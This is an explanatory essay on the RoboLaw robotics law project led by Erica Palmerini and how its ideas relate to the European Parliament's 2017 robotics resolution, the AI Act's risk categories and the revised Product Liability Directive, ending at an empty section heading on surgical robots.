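# Erica Palmerini's RoboLaw project and the EU debates on the AI Act and AI liability

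## What RoboLaw was and how it reached the European Parliament

RoboLaw was a research project on the law and ethics of robots that ran from 2012 to 2014, funded mostly by the European Union. Erica Palmerini, a professor of private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, coordinated it. Its final document, *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* (the Guidelines), came out in September 2014 and made recommendations to European lawmakers on driverless cars, surgical robots, robotic prostheses and care robots. About ten years later, the EU passed a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, and a revised Product Liability Directive. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it.

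It is hard to establish how much RoboLaw influenced those measures. A later text may cite the project, or someone from the project may have advised the people who drafted the law. The ideas may also just be similar, which proves little on its own because many lawyers were working on the same problems.

RoboLaw's *Project Description* gives an EU contribution of €1,497,966, a start date of 1 March 2012 and a planned length of 24 months. The project ended about four months late, on 30 June 2014, according to *Regulating Emerging Robotic Technologies in Europe*, the project record of Tilburg University, one of the partners. Pisa led with a team of lawyers and robotics researchers. Tilburg studied the cars, LMU Munich joined Pisa on the surgical robots, and philosophers in Munich and at the Humboldt University in Berlin worked on human enhancement, the use of technology to push the body past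 its normal abilities. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, also lists three meetings with outsiders, in Reading and Munich in 2013 and in Pisa in January 2014. The Munich meeting included insurers, car companies, trade unions, surgeons who operate with robots and "cyborg associations".

### Are the existing laws enough?

The project started because researchers and manufacturers complained that they could not judge the legal risks of their work until someone had worked out how the law applied to robots. So the team asked whether existing law was adequate or legislators needed to write new rules, and it tested cases against the law of several countries, including Italy, Germany, the United States, Japan and China. It found no law specific to robots in those countries. The relevant rules came from the ordinary law of safety, liability, intellectual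 property, data protection and contract.

Most of the later argument is about liability, the duty to pay for harm. Suppose a care robot drops an elderly man while lifting him out of bed. Under fault-based liability, he gets compensation only if someone, perhaps the nurse who set up the robot, acted carelessly or unlawfully. Under strict liability, the person designated by law, such as the robot's owner, has to pay once the man shows that the robot caused his injury, even if nobody was careless. Product liability applies to the producer. Under a 1985 EU directive, the man has to prove his damage, a defect in the robot and the causal link between the two, but not that the producer was careless.

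A directive sets a result that each member state must reach through its own national law, so the details can differ from country to country. The AI Act is a regulation, the other main form of EU legislation, which applies directly and in the same words across the Union.

The RoboLaw team worried that a victim might be unable to show whether the hardware, the self-learning software, a sensor or something in the room caused an accident. But it also worried that heavy liability might keep useful machines off the market, which it called a chilling effect.

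Andrea Bertolini, a younger private lawyer in Pisa who wrote much of the project's work on liability, explained the method for a general audience in *RoboLaw* (2014), an article on the robotics news site Robohub. If someone invented a time machine tomorrow and the first traveller failed to come back, he wrote, the traveller's spouse could sue the inventors at once, and a judge would have to find some rule to decide the case. Some law likewise already applies to robots, so the useful question is which incentives it creates for producers and users, and whether society wants the results.

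Bertolini called this a functional approach. For each class of machine, engineers first described how it works, ethicists identified the issues it raises, and lawyers then worked out which rules apply, what effects they have and whether other rules would work better. Autonomy alone did not determine whether a machine raised serious legal problems, since a robotic vacuum cleaner and a driverless car both operate unattended but only the car raises them. Bertolini accepted that a robot able to set its own goals might have to count as more than a product, but he regarded such robots as science fiction, and as undesirable because people want robots that do what they are told.

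Prostheses illustrate the method. A person wears a robotic hand everywhere, so the same fault might break a cup or crash a car. A producer liable for all such damage would face unpredictable costs in a small market. Applying the functional method means judging whether this result is acceptable. Bertolini thought it was not, partly because the EU has ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which obliges it to promote assistive technology. His argument depends on the economic prediction that liability would deter producers, which he supported more with reasoning than with measurements.

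The team's general answer was that robots need neither a special code of their own nor, in every case, new rules. It preferred a case-by-case approach, with rules for one class of application at a time. Bertolini and Palmerini set out the main proposals in a paper for the European Parliament, "Regulating Robotics: A Challenge for Europe", which is part of the collection by Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues (2014), *Upcoming Issues of EU Law*:

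- For driverless cars, lawmakers would build on existing motor insurance.
- For prostheses, a no-fault scheme, meaning a fund that pays victims without proof of fault or defect, would replace lawsuits against the producer.
- Patients harmed in robotic surgery would sue the surgeon or the hospital, and the hospital could then recover its costs from the producer.
- Surgeons would need a European certificate before they could operate with a robot.
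- Care robots would carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box and might, in some cases, become legal persons in the way that companies are.
- European standards bodies would write narrow safety standards for each class of device and update them often, leaving compensation to other rules.
- On human enhancement, the EU would start a public debate and draw up guidelines.

### The paper for Parliament

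Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had asked for the paper, one of five on upcoming questions of EU law, for a workshop on 24 September 2014. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna announced in a press release dated 25 September that Palmerini, accompanied by Bertolini, had presented the project's final document in Brussels.

According to two footnotes on the first page of the 2014 Parliament paper, Palmerini wrote the parts on the EU's role, fundamental rights, robots in healthcare and human enhancement. Bertolini wrote the rest, which covers the economic case, the definition of a robot, the functional method, liability and standards. The passages on the no-fault fund and the robot as a legal person therefore come from Bertolini's chapters, not Palmerini's.

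Palmerini's most distinctive contribution concerns the kind of rule that suits robots. She began with the case for soft law, meaning codes of conduct, technical standards and other non-binding rules. Research teams work across borders, and legislation is slow to catch up with a new technology and to keep up as it changes. A standards body can revise a standard far more easily than a parliament can amend a statute. Soft rules can also gain some legal weight indirectly, because technical standards help define due care.

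She then gave several reasons why soft law is not enough. A soft rule for all of Europe has to fit many legal systems, so its drafters either stick to generalities that no one disputes or go into technical detail about safety, and either way they leave out the ethical questions. Because compliance is voluntary, soft law also provides little legal certainty. Palmerini doubted that the largely private bodies that write the standards would put constitutional values ahead of their own interests. Even a body that does its job well, such as the International Organization for Standardization, is mainly concerned with safety and leaves most questions of fundamental rights to others.

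She recommended combining non-binding guidance with binding rules. For general guidance, she suggested that a robotics code could follow the model of the EU's non-binding 2008 code of conduct for nanotechnology research. Products that complied would count as safe and ethically acceptable, and therefore fit for sale throughout the EU, which would give firms a commercial reason to comply. She thought binding EU rules could be necessary for liability, privacy, safety standards and staff qualifications.

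Her criteria for moving a subject into the binding group are the technology's worth to European society, the importance of the interests at stake and the strength of the guarantees people need. These are loose enough that a legislator could use them to justify a great deal. She was also more flexible than Bertolini about what a binding instrument should cover. It could cover a single application, or a theme such as liability that concerns several technologies. This leaves room for a horizontal law, one that covers a technology across all sectors, at least on liability.

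In her chapters, Palmerini used fundamental rights both to set limits on robotics and to set priorities for it. She argued that if a robot would harm dignity, health or privacy and careful design could not prevent this, producers should not make it, and a ban or moratorium could reinforce that limit. A machine that helps people exercise their rights, in her view, deserves more favourable rules than one that does not. Healthcare was her main example because the same device can both support people's rights and threaten them. A care robot may let an elderly woman go on living at home, but may also collect sensitive data about her all day. Palmerini wanted stricter safety standards for such devices than for general-purpose ones, together with incentives to develop them.

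She was more tentative about enhancement. She considered the line between therapy and enhancement blurred but hard to give up, since health systems and insurers use it to decide what to pay for. Her case for EU action was largely practical. If one country banned a procedure and its neighbour allowed it, it would be unclear whether a clinic could advertise across the border, or whether the first country could turn away a citizen who had had it done.

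### From the workshop to the 2017 resolution

On 20 January 2015, four months after the workshop, the Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics and artificial intelligence. Europe Regulates Robotics Summer School's *Dr. Bertolini will present his research on the Regulation of Robotics* (2016), a notice from a course that Bertolini directed in Pisa, credits his appearance at the September 2014 workshop with starting the debate that led to the group. The dates are consistent with this, but the notice comes from an interested party, and no statement from the committee confirms it.

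Bertolini's later involvement is better documented. He spoke on liability and risk management at the committee's public hearing on 21 April 2016, according to Europe Regulates Robotics Summer School's *Dr. Bertolini's presentation on the Regulation of Robotics at the JURI Committee* (2016). Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who drafted the committee's report, published a first version on 31 May 2016 and the final one in January 2017. Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to its own summary.

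In its resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive, because Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself. The resolution did not change the law. Members wanted the Commission to choose, after a thorough evaluation, between strict liability and what they called a risk management approach, which focuses on the person best able to reduce a risk and deal with its consequences. They said that under either approach, victims of personal injury should not receive less compensation because a machine had caused the harm. They also said that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

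They also favoured compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund for cases that no insurance covers. They were less firm in the body of the resolution, where they asked the Commission to explore compulsory insurance as one option among several, than in the annex, where they said that such a scheme "should be established". Other options included limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who paid into a fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund.

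The resolution does not mention RoboLaw. Nor do the motion and explanatory statement in Delvaux (2017), *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, or any part of Delvaux (2016), *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*. Delvaux wrote only that the working group had consulted experts "from very diverse backgrounds" and had included their contributions. The resolution's annex refers to consulting an unnamed European project "dedicated to robotics and neuroscience", but that would be an odd description of a law and ethics project that had ended in 2014.

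Several passages nevertheless follow RoboLaw texts closely. In its final report on CORDIS, the team wrote that robots cannot be liable for acts or omissions that damage third parties; that a manufacturer, owner or user may be liable if the robot's behaviour can be traced back to them and they could have foreseen and avoided it; and that strict liability may apply if the robot counts as a dangerous object or falls under product liability rules. Delvaux's draft makes the same points in the same order and in much the same words, including the dangerous object example. The final resolution keeps the passage but drops the two examples of when strict liability may apply. RoboLaw's version is older, since it mentions an article still due to appear in 2015.

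Delvaux's sentence on intellectual property also opens almost exactly as the project's does, and her demand for minimum professional requirements for surgeons shares several phrases with Bertolini's chapter in the 2014 Parliament paper. By far the most likely explanation is that whoever drafted these passages was working from RoboLaw material, though a common source is possible.

The risk management paragraph is harder to trace. Delvaux's draft made strict liability the rule and did not mention risk management as an alternative. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *From RoboLaw Project to the New European Regulation* describes Bertolini's proposal to the committee in nearly the exact words that Parliament adopted. But the article is undated, so the school may have taken the words from Parliament's text. Bertolini had spoken to the committee about risk management before the draft came out, so he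 is a probable source of the idea, whoever wrote the sentence. The school's broader statement that RoboLaw "contributes to the drafting" of new European rules is self-promotion, though the parallels give it some support.

Parliament adopted much less of the method. Delvaux kept separate sections for cars, care robots, medical robots and enhancement, and added drones. But members asked for a common EU definition of a smart robot, with autonomy as a main element, and argued that the ordinary liability rules may become less adequate as robots become more autonomous. Bertolini had argued in 2014 that no useful legal definition of a robot exists and that autonomy alone does not justify new law.

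### Electronic persons

The resolution's most famous item is the last option that members asked the Commission to study. Under it, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could eventually have the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause.

Bertolini's idea in the 2014 Parliament paper was narrower. He suggested that in some cases the law could treat a care robot as a separate entity with its own capital, much as it treats a company. The robot could earn fees for its services, pay part of them to its owner as a dividend and keep the rest to cover claims. It could also make certain authorised transactions, such as a sale. He stressed that this would be a policy choice and would imply nothing about the robot's nature, and that the people who supplied the capital would ultimately bear the cost. He added that insurance could achieve some of the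 same results. The proposal depends on the robot having enough money to pay its victims, and he did not say how that amount would be set.

The project's final report was cautious too. No legal system the team had studied recognised robots as persons. Legislators could change that, but they would have to decide how a robot registers, how it owns property and who represents it in court. Palmerini's own chapters do not propose making robots legal persons. She wrote that technologies serving vulnerable people might deserve a "peculiar legal status". In context, this seems to mean favourable rules for a class of device.

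Delvaux's 2016 draft included a fund that could receive investments, donations and payments to robots for their services. Those payments were very like the fees in Bertolini's scheme, but the draft went well beyond him by giving electronic persons "specific rights and obligations". Parliament dropped the payments and that phrase, and added "in the long run". The final text still tied electronic personhood to a robot's sophistication, whereas Bertolini's test was whether a company-like structure would be useful.

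Delvaux and Bertolini soon had to clarify that they did not regard robots as people. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Kalogeraki, 2017) reports that, in the debate on the eve of the vote, Delvaux told members that robots are not human beings and that there was no question of treating them as such. Bertolini responded to the committee's report with a position paper, and Europe Regulates Robotics Summer School's *Dr. Bertolini presents a position paper* sums up his message as "Robots are Things! (hopefully useful ones)". He had likewise called a robot a product without rights in a 2014 article, though the same article floated legal personhood for robot companions.

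## The AI Act: one law for all AI, sorted by risk

In 2017 Parliament asked for rules on robots. In April 2021 the Commission proposed a broader regulation covering artificial intelligence in every sector, which the EU adopted as the AI Act in June 2024. RoboLaw had advised against a single law even for robots. But the Act's strictest duties depend largely on what a system is for, which is closer to RoboLaw's approach.

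### Why RoboLaw opposed a single law of robots

In his chapters of the 2014 Parliament paper, Bertolini argued that a law of robots would first have to establish which machines it covered, and that the word "robot" was too vague for that. The word comes from a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek and originally meant forced labour. The dictionary he consulted still defined a robot as a machine that looks like a person and walks or talks, which excludes most industrial and surgical robots. Researchers' definitions were more precise, but each suited its author's field, and they contradicted one another.

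Whether something was a robot did not depend on autonomy either. A surgical robot counts as a robot even though it moves only as the surgeon directs, while a cash machine works unattended and does not count as one. Bertolini wrote a loose description that covered physical machines and pure software, whether controlled by a person or acting alone, but he warned that it should not determine which rules apply. For legal work he preferred to sort robots by physical form, autonomy, function, surroundings and interaction with people.

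Sorted this way, robots have little in common that matters to a lawmaker. A driverless car and a robot vacuum cleaner both work unattended, but the car raises issues that the vacuum cleaner does not, because it could prevent road deaths, help disabled people travel alone and change the layout of cities. A driverless car and a prosthetic hand share little technology, but both raise the question of who pays when they malfunction. Even there, Bertolini chose insurance for the car and a fund for the prosthesis, partly because prostheses have too few users to attract insurers. He concluded that the EU should not write a general code for robots, an idea he called a science fiction exercise.

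This is a good argument against a single rule on compensation, but a weaker one against other general rules, because some duties may suit many machines. Bertolini himself wanted care robots to have black boxes and patients to have access to the data that surgical robots record. Palmerini was more flexible on this point and wrote of a "widely perceived need for a general frame of reference".

Six members of the project returned to the definition five weeks after Parliament's resolution, in *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017). They proposed that a robot's distinguishing feature is its ability to carry out a programme. A traffic light is also a robot by that test, and differs from a driverless car only in complexity. This definition is coherent but far too broad to be useful in a statute. They also wrote that robotics as a whole is a proper subject for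 regulators because it involves some degree of autonomy. That is in some tension with Bertolini's chapters, although he was one of the six.

### One application at a time

Under the case-by-case approach, lawmakers first assess how a class of machine affects people's fundamental rights, then decide whether society wants more or less of it and choose rules to match. Bertolini's other criteria included market failures, effects on competition, the novelty of the technology, its likely present and future uses, and whether it has both military and civilian uses. He did not rank or weight them, so two legislators could apply them to the same device and disagree.

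He also saw a risk in excessive strictness. If Europe made a device too expensive to develop, firms elsewhere would build it to their own countries' standards, and Europeans might later import it with those standards built in. That would happen only if the EU accepted those standards. It could instead apply its own safety rules to imports, as it does with machinery.

In this scheme, technical standards would ensure safety. Bertolini found the existing directives too general because one covered both exoskeletons and surgical gloves, and another covered almost anything with linked moving parts. He proposed standards that could cover a class as narrow as upper-limb prostheses, and a binding act that would require producers to meet them before selling their products. In 2014 no such standard existed for robotic prostheses, although the International Organization for Standardization had recently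 adopted one for personal care robots.

### How the AI Act works

The Act starts with the kind of definition that Bertolini had avoided. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, concludes that the control system of a robot that learns and acts with some autonomy would probably qualify. A traffic light on a fixed timer would not, because it infers nothing. The definition is still very wide, and Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, says it could include a smart toothbrush.

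The Act's duties depend on a system's category, and most systems that meet its definition of AI face few or none. Article 5 bans some practices, such as most uses of software to infer employees' emotions at work. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or intimate images of real people without their consent. Under Article 50's transparency duties, providers must mark synthetic images, sound and text in a form that machines can detect, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose them. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

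Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk, and subject to the Act's strictest duties short of a ban, if it meets either of two tests. The first is that the system is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an independent body to assess it. The second is that the system has a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas including employment, education, law enforcement, migration, justice and access to essential services. A provider who believes that a system on this list poses no serious risk can document the reasons and treat it as not high-risk.

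Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. They must also have the system assessed before sale and monitor it afterwards. The Act states these requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a provider who follows the standards has complied.

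These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the dates are now 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Systems on the market before those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte.

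The delay is evidence against one of the hopes behind RoboLaw, that standards bodies would respond faster than parliaments. Palmerini and Bertolini both expected this, but with the AI Act the legislature finished first and then had to wait for the standards. Bertolini had much narrower standards in mind. These might be quicker to write, but he would have needed many more of them.

### Is the high-risk list RoboLaw's method?

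The two approaches are similar to the extent that both give more weight to how a technology is used than to the technique behind it. Software that compares faces, for example, may be subject to few duties when used in a photo album and heavy ones when used at a border.

Once a system is high-risk, the Act applies broadly the same requirements to it whether it screens job applicants or stops a robot's arm, while RoboLaw would have written different rules for each. RoboLaw also had no risk tiers. It weighed what a machine could do for people against the harm it might cause, and Palmerini wanted favourable rules for devices that help people exercise their rights. The Act's categories are based on possible harm, and its main concessions, such as simpler documentation, go to smaller companies, whether they make prostheses or hiring software. It would therefore be misleading to call RoboLaw "risk-based"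 in the Act's sense.

It is also debatable how far the Act itself measures risk. Bertolini points out that the legislators set no method for calculating how dangerous an application is, and that the systems on the list differ greatly. He imagines two industrial robots in similar settings, both using AI to avoid obstacles. Only one needs an assessment by an independent body, so only that one is high-risk. He regards the list as a set of policy choices, which legislators are entitled to make. He thinks relying on such choices matters less for safety duties than it would for liability, where two people with the same injury could have different rights.

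None of this shows that the drafters of the Act used RoboLaw. Bertolini traces many of the Act's requirements to the ethics guidelines of an expert group that the Commission appointed in 2018. The citations of the project's work come from academic writing about the law. Mahler cites the 2017 article in a footnote, among several earlier works on robots and regulation. Bertolini supports his preference for class-by-class rules with an article he published in 2013, during the project, and elsewhere cites a 2016 chapter he wrote with Palmerini. His citations show that the project's own members still used its ideas.

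### A care robot under both approaches

Suppose an elderly woman lives alone with a robot that fetches things, steadies her when she stands up, reminds her to take her medicine and calls her daughter in an emergency.

Under RoboLaw's approach, lawmakers would start with the user's rights, weighing her independence against her privacy and the chance that she becomes attached to the robot. In her chapter on healthcare, Palmerini adds that a partly autonomous robot may do something unexpected, and a frail user may be unable to stop it. This was one reason Palmerini wanted stricter standards.

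The next question would be how to encourage the use of a machine that does more good than harm. The 2014 Parliament paper suggests long-term care insurance that would pay to buy or lease a care robot, with tax relief for people who take out a policy early enough. Compensation for accidents would need its own rules. Bertolini admitted that he could not complete the analysis, because care robots might do so many different things that no one could yet assess their risks in detail.

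Under the AI Act, a lawyer would instead assess the robot function by function. Suppose it counts as a machine under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a safety law that excludes some household appliances. If a machine-learning system stops the arm when the woman is in the way, and keeps learning in use, it is high-risk because it performs a safety function and the regulation requires an independent assessment of it. The medicine reminder is probably not high-risk, because the 2026 amendments exclude software that only assists the user, although SRD Rechtsanwälte warn that a system can still qualify if its failure would endanger someone's health. If the robot also judges the woman's mood from her face, that function is high-risk by the other route, because the Act lists emotion recognition among its high-risk uses. If the robot talks to her, its provider must make sure she knows that she is dealing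 with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

Unlike RoboLaw's method, the Act thus gives firm answers about particular components. It does not address whether society should help her pay for the robot. The Machinery Regulation, which will apply in full from 2027, covers some of the concerns about her relationship with the robot. As Mahler explains, manufacturers will have to consider psychological stress as well as physical injury, including whether a robot's height might intimidate a patient. The robot must also respond to people appropriately and be able to explain its planned actions to its operator.

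Mahler also points out gaps. Both laws require that a person be able to supervise the robot, but the Machinery Regulation does not specify when someone must supervise it. It governs the sale of machines much more than their use. How a robot should handle what its sensors record in a home, or how much say a patient should have in robot-assisted treatment, depends on other laws or on rules that do not yet exist. He still does not call for a single law on smart robots, because he thinks questions about use often depend too much on context for general legislation. He would instead add rules step by step as experience accumulates, an approach close to RoboLaw's.

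### The argument over horizontal law

Leenes and colleagues described the underlying dilemma before the Act existed. A law that names a particular technology soon goes out of date, so regulators should target harmful effects and use technology-neutral terms, which do not depend on how a device works. But general terms can leave firms unsure what they must do.

Surgical robots show what neutrality can miss. At the time, EU law regulated the Da Vinci system, which a surgeon operates from a console, as a medical device, like scissors and scalpels. The law covered the machine's design but not the surgeon's training, although much of the risk depends on how the surgeon and machine work together. Prostheses pose a deeper problem. The law separates persons from things, and more general wording would not settle which category a device belongs to once it is a permanent part of someone's body. The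 question arises, for instance, when a guard asks the wearer to remove it.

Legislators defended a horizontal law in the preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendments, writing that the Act lays down common rules to ensure "a consistent and high level of protection of public interests" in health, safety and fundamental rights. The strongest argument for a horizontal law is probably that it fills gaps. Product safety law already covered machines, but it was not designed to protect a job applicant from biased software. Mahler makes a similar point about robots: the Machinery Regulation protects health and safety, while the AI Act can deal with threats to other rights if, for example, someone programs a robot for police work. General-purpose models are even harder to regulate case by case, because they belong to no single class of application.

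Bertolini argues against a single rule for all AI, at least for liability. Legal systems deliberately treat doctors, drivers and financial firms differently, he argues, and a single rule would override those choices. It would be too strict for some systems and too lenient for others. Neutral wording also does not guarantee that a law will last, since the EU had to revise even its neutrally worded 1985 product liability directive. He would regulate only the classes of systems that need it, such as prostheses, medical tools, driverless cars or high-frequency trading. He expects that lawmakers would eventually stop regulating AI as such and go back to regulating medicine, traffic and markets, taking account of the AI in each.

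He concedes that passing many separate laws would take more time and money, though he expects the debates to be more focused. The larger drawback, which he mentions least, is that people affected by a given class of AI have only the older law until lawmakers reach that class. His case is therefore stronger for compensation, where courts can always fall back on general rules, than for safety duties that have to be in place before anyone gets hurt. He accepts part of this, since he would be willing to use the Act's high-risk category to define the scope of a new liability law.

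In 2026 the EU moved partly in his direction. For machines, including many robots, the Omnibus replaced direct application of most of the AI Act with what its preamble calls a "sectoral approach". The stated reasons, as quoted by EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, are the specific nature of the machinery sector and the need for simpler rules. The legal guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission can also limit particular duties under the Act where other product laws protect people equally well. This approach still differs considerably from RoboLaw's, because the requirements will come from the horizontal law and machinery is a far broader class than care robots or prostheses.

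### From liability to advance compliance

Bertolini also objects to the order in which the EU acted. In his 2025 study, he dates the debate to Parliament's work in 2014 and 2015 and calls what followed a "great reversal". The EU initially planned binding rules on liability and voluntary rules on everything else. Parliament took this approach in its 2017 resolution, as did the Commission in 2018, when it announced one group of experts to advise on liability and another to draft ethical principles. In 2019 the second group published voluntary guidelines asking firms to provide for human oversight, transparency and five other things.

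After Ursula von der Leyen became Commission President in December 2019, the AI Act turned much of the ethical guidance into legal requirements that firms must meet before selling a system, while a common European liability regime for AI became a lower priority. Bertolini writes that it is still unproven whether industry or consumers benefit from this change.

His chronology is sound, though he is hardly neutral, since he advised Parliament on liability throughout. His account also fits Parliament's 2017 programme better than RoboLaw's 2014 one. In the 2014 Parliament paper, he doubted that the threat of lawsuits makes products safer and wanted binding standards to ensure safety before sale. He paired those standards with separate rules to compensate victims quickly, which the AI Act does not contain. If the care robot drops the woman, she will have to claim under another law.

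## The revised Product Liability Directive: who must prove what

The 1985 Product Liability Directive still applies, but a revised version will govern products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Bertolini and the EU legislators both thought the 1985 version made victims prove too much. Bertolini often proposed stopping victims from suing the producer and paying them in some other way, whereas the legislators made the producer easier to sue.

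### Separating safety from compensation

In theory, product liability gives producers a reason to prevent accidents and compensates the victims. In the 2014 Parliament paper, Bertolini argued that it did both badly, in Europe and in the United States. He saw no substantial gain in safety. Proving a defect took complex litigation, especially when the problem lay in the design, and legal costs used up money that could have gone to victims. Some victims never sued because the outcome was so uncertain. Yet the fear of claims could still have a chilling effect on producers.

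Both complaints can be true if claims are rare but large and hard to predict, since producers could then still fear a law that victims seldom use. Bertolini described the position of a company that makes prostheses this way. There is also little evidence for the claim about safety. A 2004 survey of the field listed only four empirical studies of product liability since 1978.

Bertolini proposed separating the two aims and leaving safety to his narrow technical standards. In 2014 a producer could be liable for an accident even if its device met every EU safety requirement. He thought certification under stricter standards could justify exempting the producer from lawsuits or capping what it had to pay.

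An exemption from liability lets a producer work out its costs while designing the device, but the victim then needs another source of compensation, such as insurance or a no-fault scheme. A cap on liability is a weaker measure because the victim still has to win in court. It also does little for the producer if set too high and leaves the victim partly uncompensated if set too low. The 1985 directive already allowed countries to set a cap, but only at a level Bertolini considered too high to be of much use.

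He expected producers to stay careful without the threat of lawsuits, partly because the standards would be strict and partly because a bad reputation reduces sales. But he applied the point about reputation only to competitive markets, and only a few companies worldwide made surgical robots.

### What the aircraft study can show

Bertolini's main evidence came from aviation. He wrote that the United States had exempted makers of "commercial aircrafts" from liability, that accidents had not increased, and that an industry close to collapse had recovered. His reference list includes a study of this reform by the American economists Helland and Tabarrok, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), which first appeared as a working paper.

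In 1994 Congress barred product liability claims over aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once they were more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 planes not flown by airlines or the military from 1982 to 2003, allowing for age, model and year. Once owners could no longer sue the manufacturer, the chance of an accident in a given year fell by about 11 percent. Planes that turned 18 after the law passed showed a similar drop. When the economists repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, they found no effect, which suggests that the real law caused the drop. The version published in 2012 puts the fall at 13.6 percent, according to Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013).

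Accidents went down, a stronger result than Bertolini reported. But the economists attribute the drop to the owners. People who could no longer sue flew less at night, retired planes sooner, filed more flight plans and had their aircraft inspected more often. Before the reform, they had taken less care because someone else would pay, which economists call moral hazard.

The study cannot show that producers stay careful without liability, because they had designed the planes at least 18 years earlier, when they were still liable. For new products, the economists' model predicts that a producer with less liability will spend less on safety while users take more care, so accidents could rise or fall. RoboLaw's exemptions were for new devices, and a patient under anaesthetic cannot take more care. The economists also warn that aviation is unusual because it is heavily regulated and users get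 a lot of safety information. They found the improvement only in minor accidents, though they put little weight on that breakdown.

The aircraft case is better evidence of a chilling effect. Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes because of liability, and both started again soon after the law passed. Pilots' associations had feared that manufacturers were leaving the market and lobbied for the law, even though their members were giving up the right to sue.

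Even so, Congress only put a time limit on liability, and new planes stayed fully covered. Europe already had a shorter limit, since under the 1985 directive a victim's rights expire ten years after the product reaches the market. The revised directive keeps that period but allows 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The American experience therefore supports a time limit that European producers already had, and offers little evidence on whether to exempt them from the start.

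### What the revised directive changes

Bertolini's proposals on evidence were more modest and easier to defend. Surgical robots such as the Da Vinci could record every command they received, but in 2014 neither the hospital nor the patient could normally see the recording. He wanted a law giving patients the data on request. A black box in a care robot would record what the robot sensed, how it interacted with people and, where possible, the choices it made. He expected that without such a record, users would struggle to prove that the machine had malfunctioned.

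The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) deals with the same problem through the courts. Victims must still prove that a defect caused their damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Products now include software, including AI, unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale and the specific needs of its intended users, which could matter for a robot that looks after frail people.

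A victim who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the producer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the producer to present the evidence in an understandable form, since most patients could not interpret a log of motor commands. The producer can ask for evidence from the victim in return.

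The 1985 directive contained no such rule, and it had none of the presumptions that the revised version adds. A court must now presume that a product is defective if:

- the producer fails to disclose the relevant evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The producer can rebut any of these presumptions. Much will depend on how national judges interpret "likely" and "excessive difficulties", which the directive does not define.

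Producers keep the development risk defence, which protects them if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Bertolini warned in 2014 that this defence might defeat claims over care robots, whose behaviour is hard to foresee. The revised directive narrows the defence for producers that keep control of a product after sale, for example by supplying updates, because they must also take account of scientific knowledge that emerges during that period. They also cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect appeared only after sale if it came from their software or from a missing safety update.

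A country may also remove the development risk defence for specific categories of product if it can justify this in the public interest. It could do so for care robots alone, which would be the kind of case-by-case rule RoboLaw favoured, but would increase producers' liability.

Individuals, but not companies, can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Compensation does not cover damage to the defective product itself, property used only for work, or professional data.

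The revised directive leaves little room for RoboLaw's exemptions and caps. It drops the old option of a national cap and bars member states from limiting or excluding a producer's liability to the injured person. Only a later EU law could create an exemption, for example for certified prostheses.

### Are the countries ready?

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring national laws into force, and many will be late. According to the law blog Drug & Device Law (2026), by September Croatia and Lithuania had adopted their laws, twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken only initial steps. Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive*, found no publicly known progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

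Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to a press release from the governing coalition (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The German bill kept the development risk defence except for genetic engineering products, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, the business owner Alex Januschewsky reported on his blog (*Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

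These delays matter to victims because a person generally cannot base a claim against a private company on a directive alone. Where a country is late in passing its new law, courts will have to apply the old one and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the old wording allows.

### A patient hurt by a surgical robot

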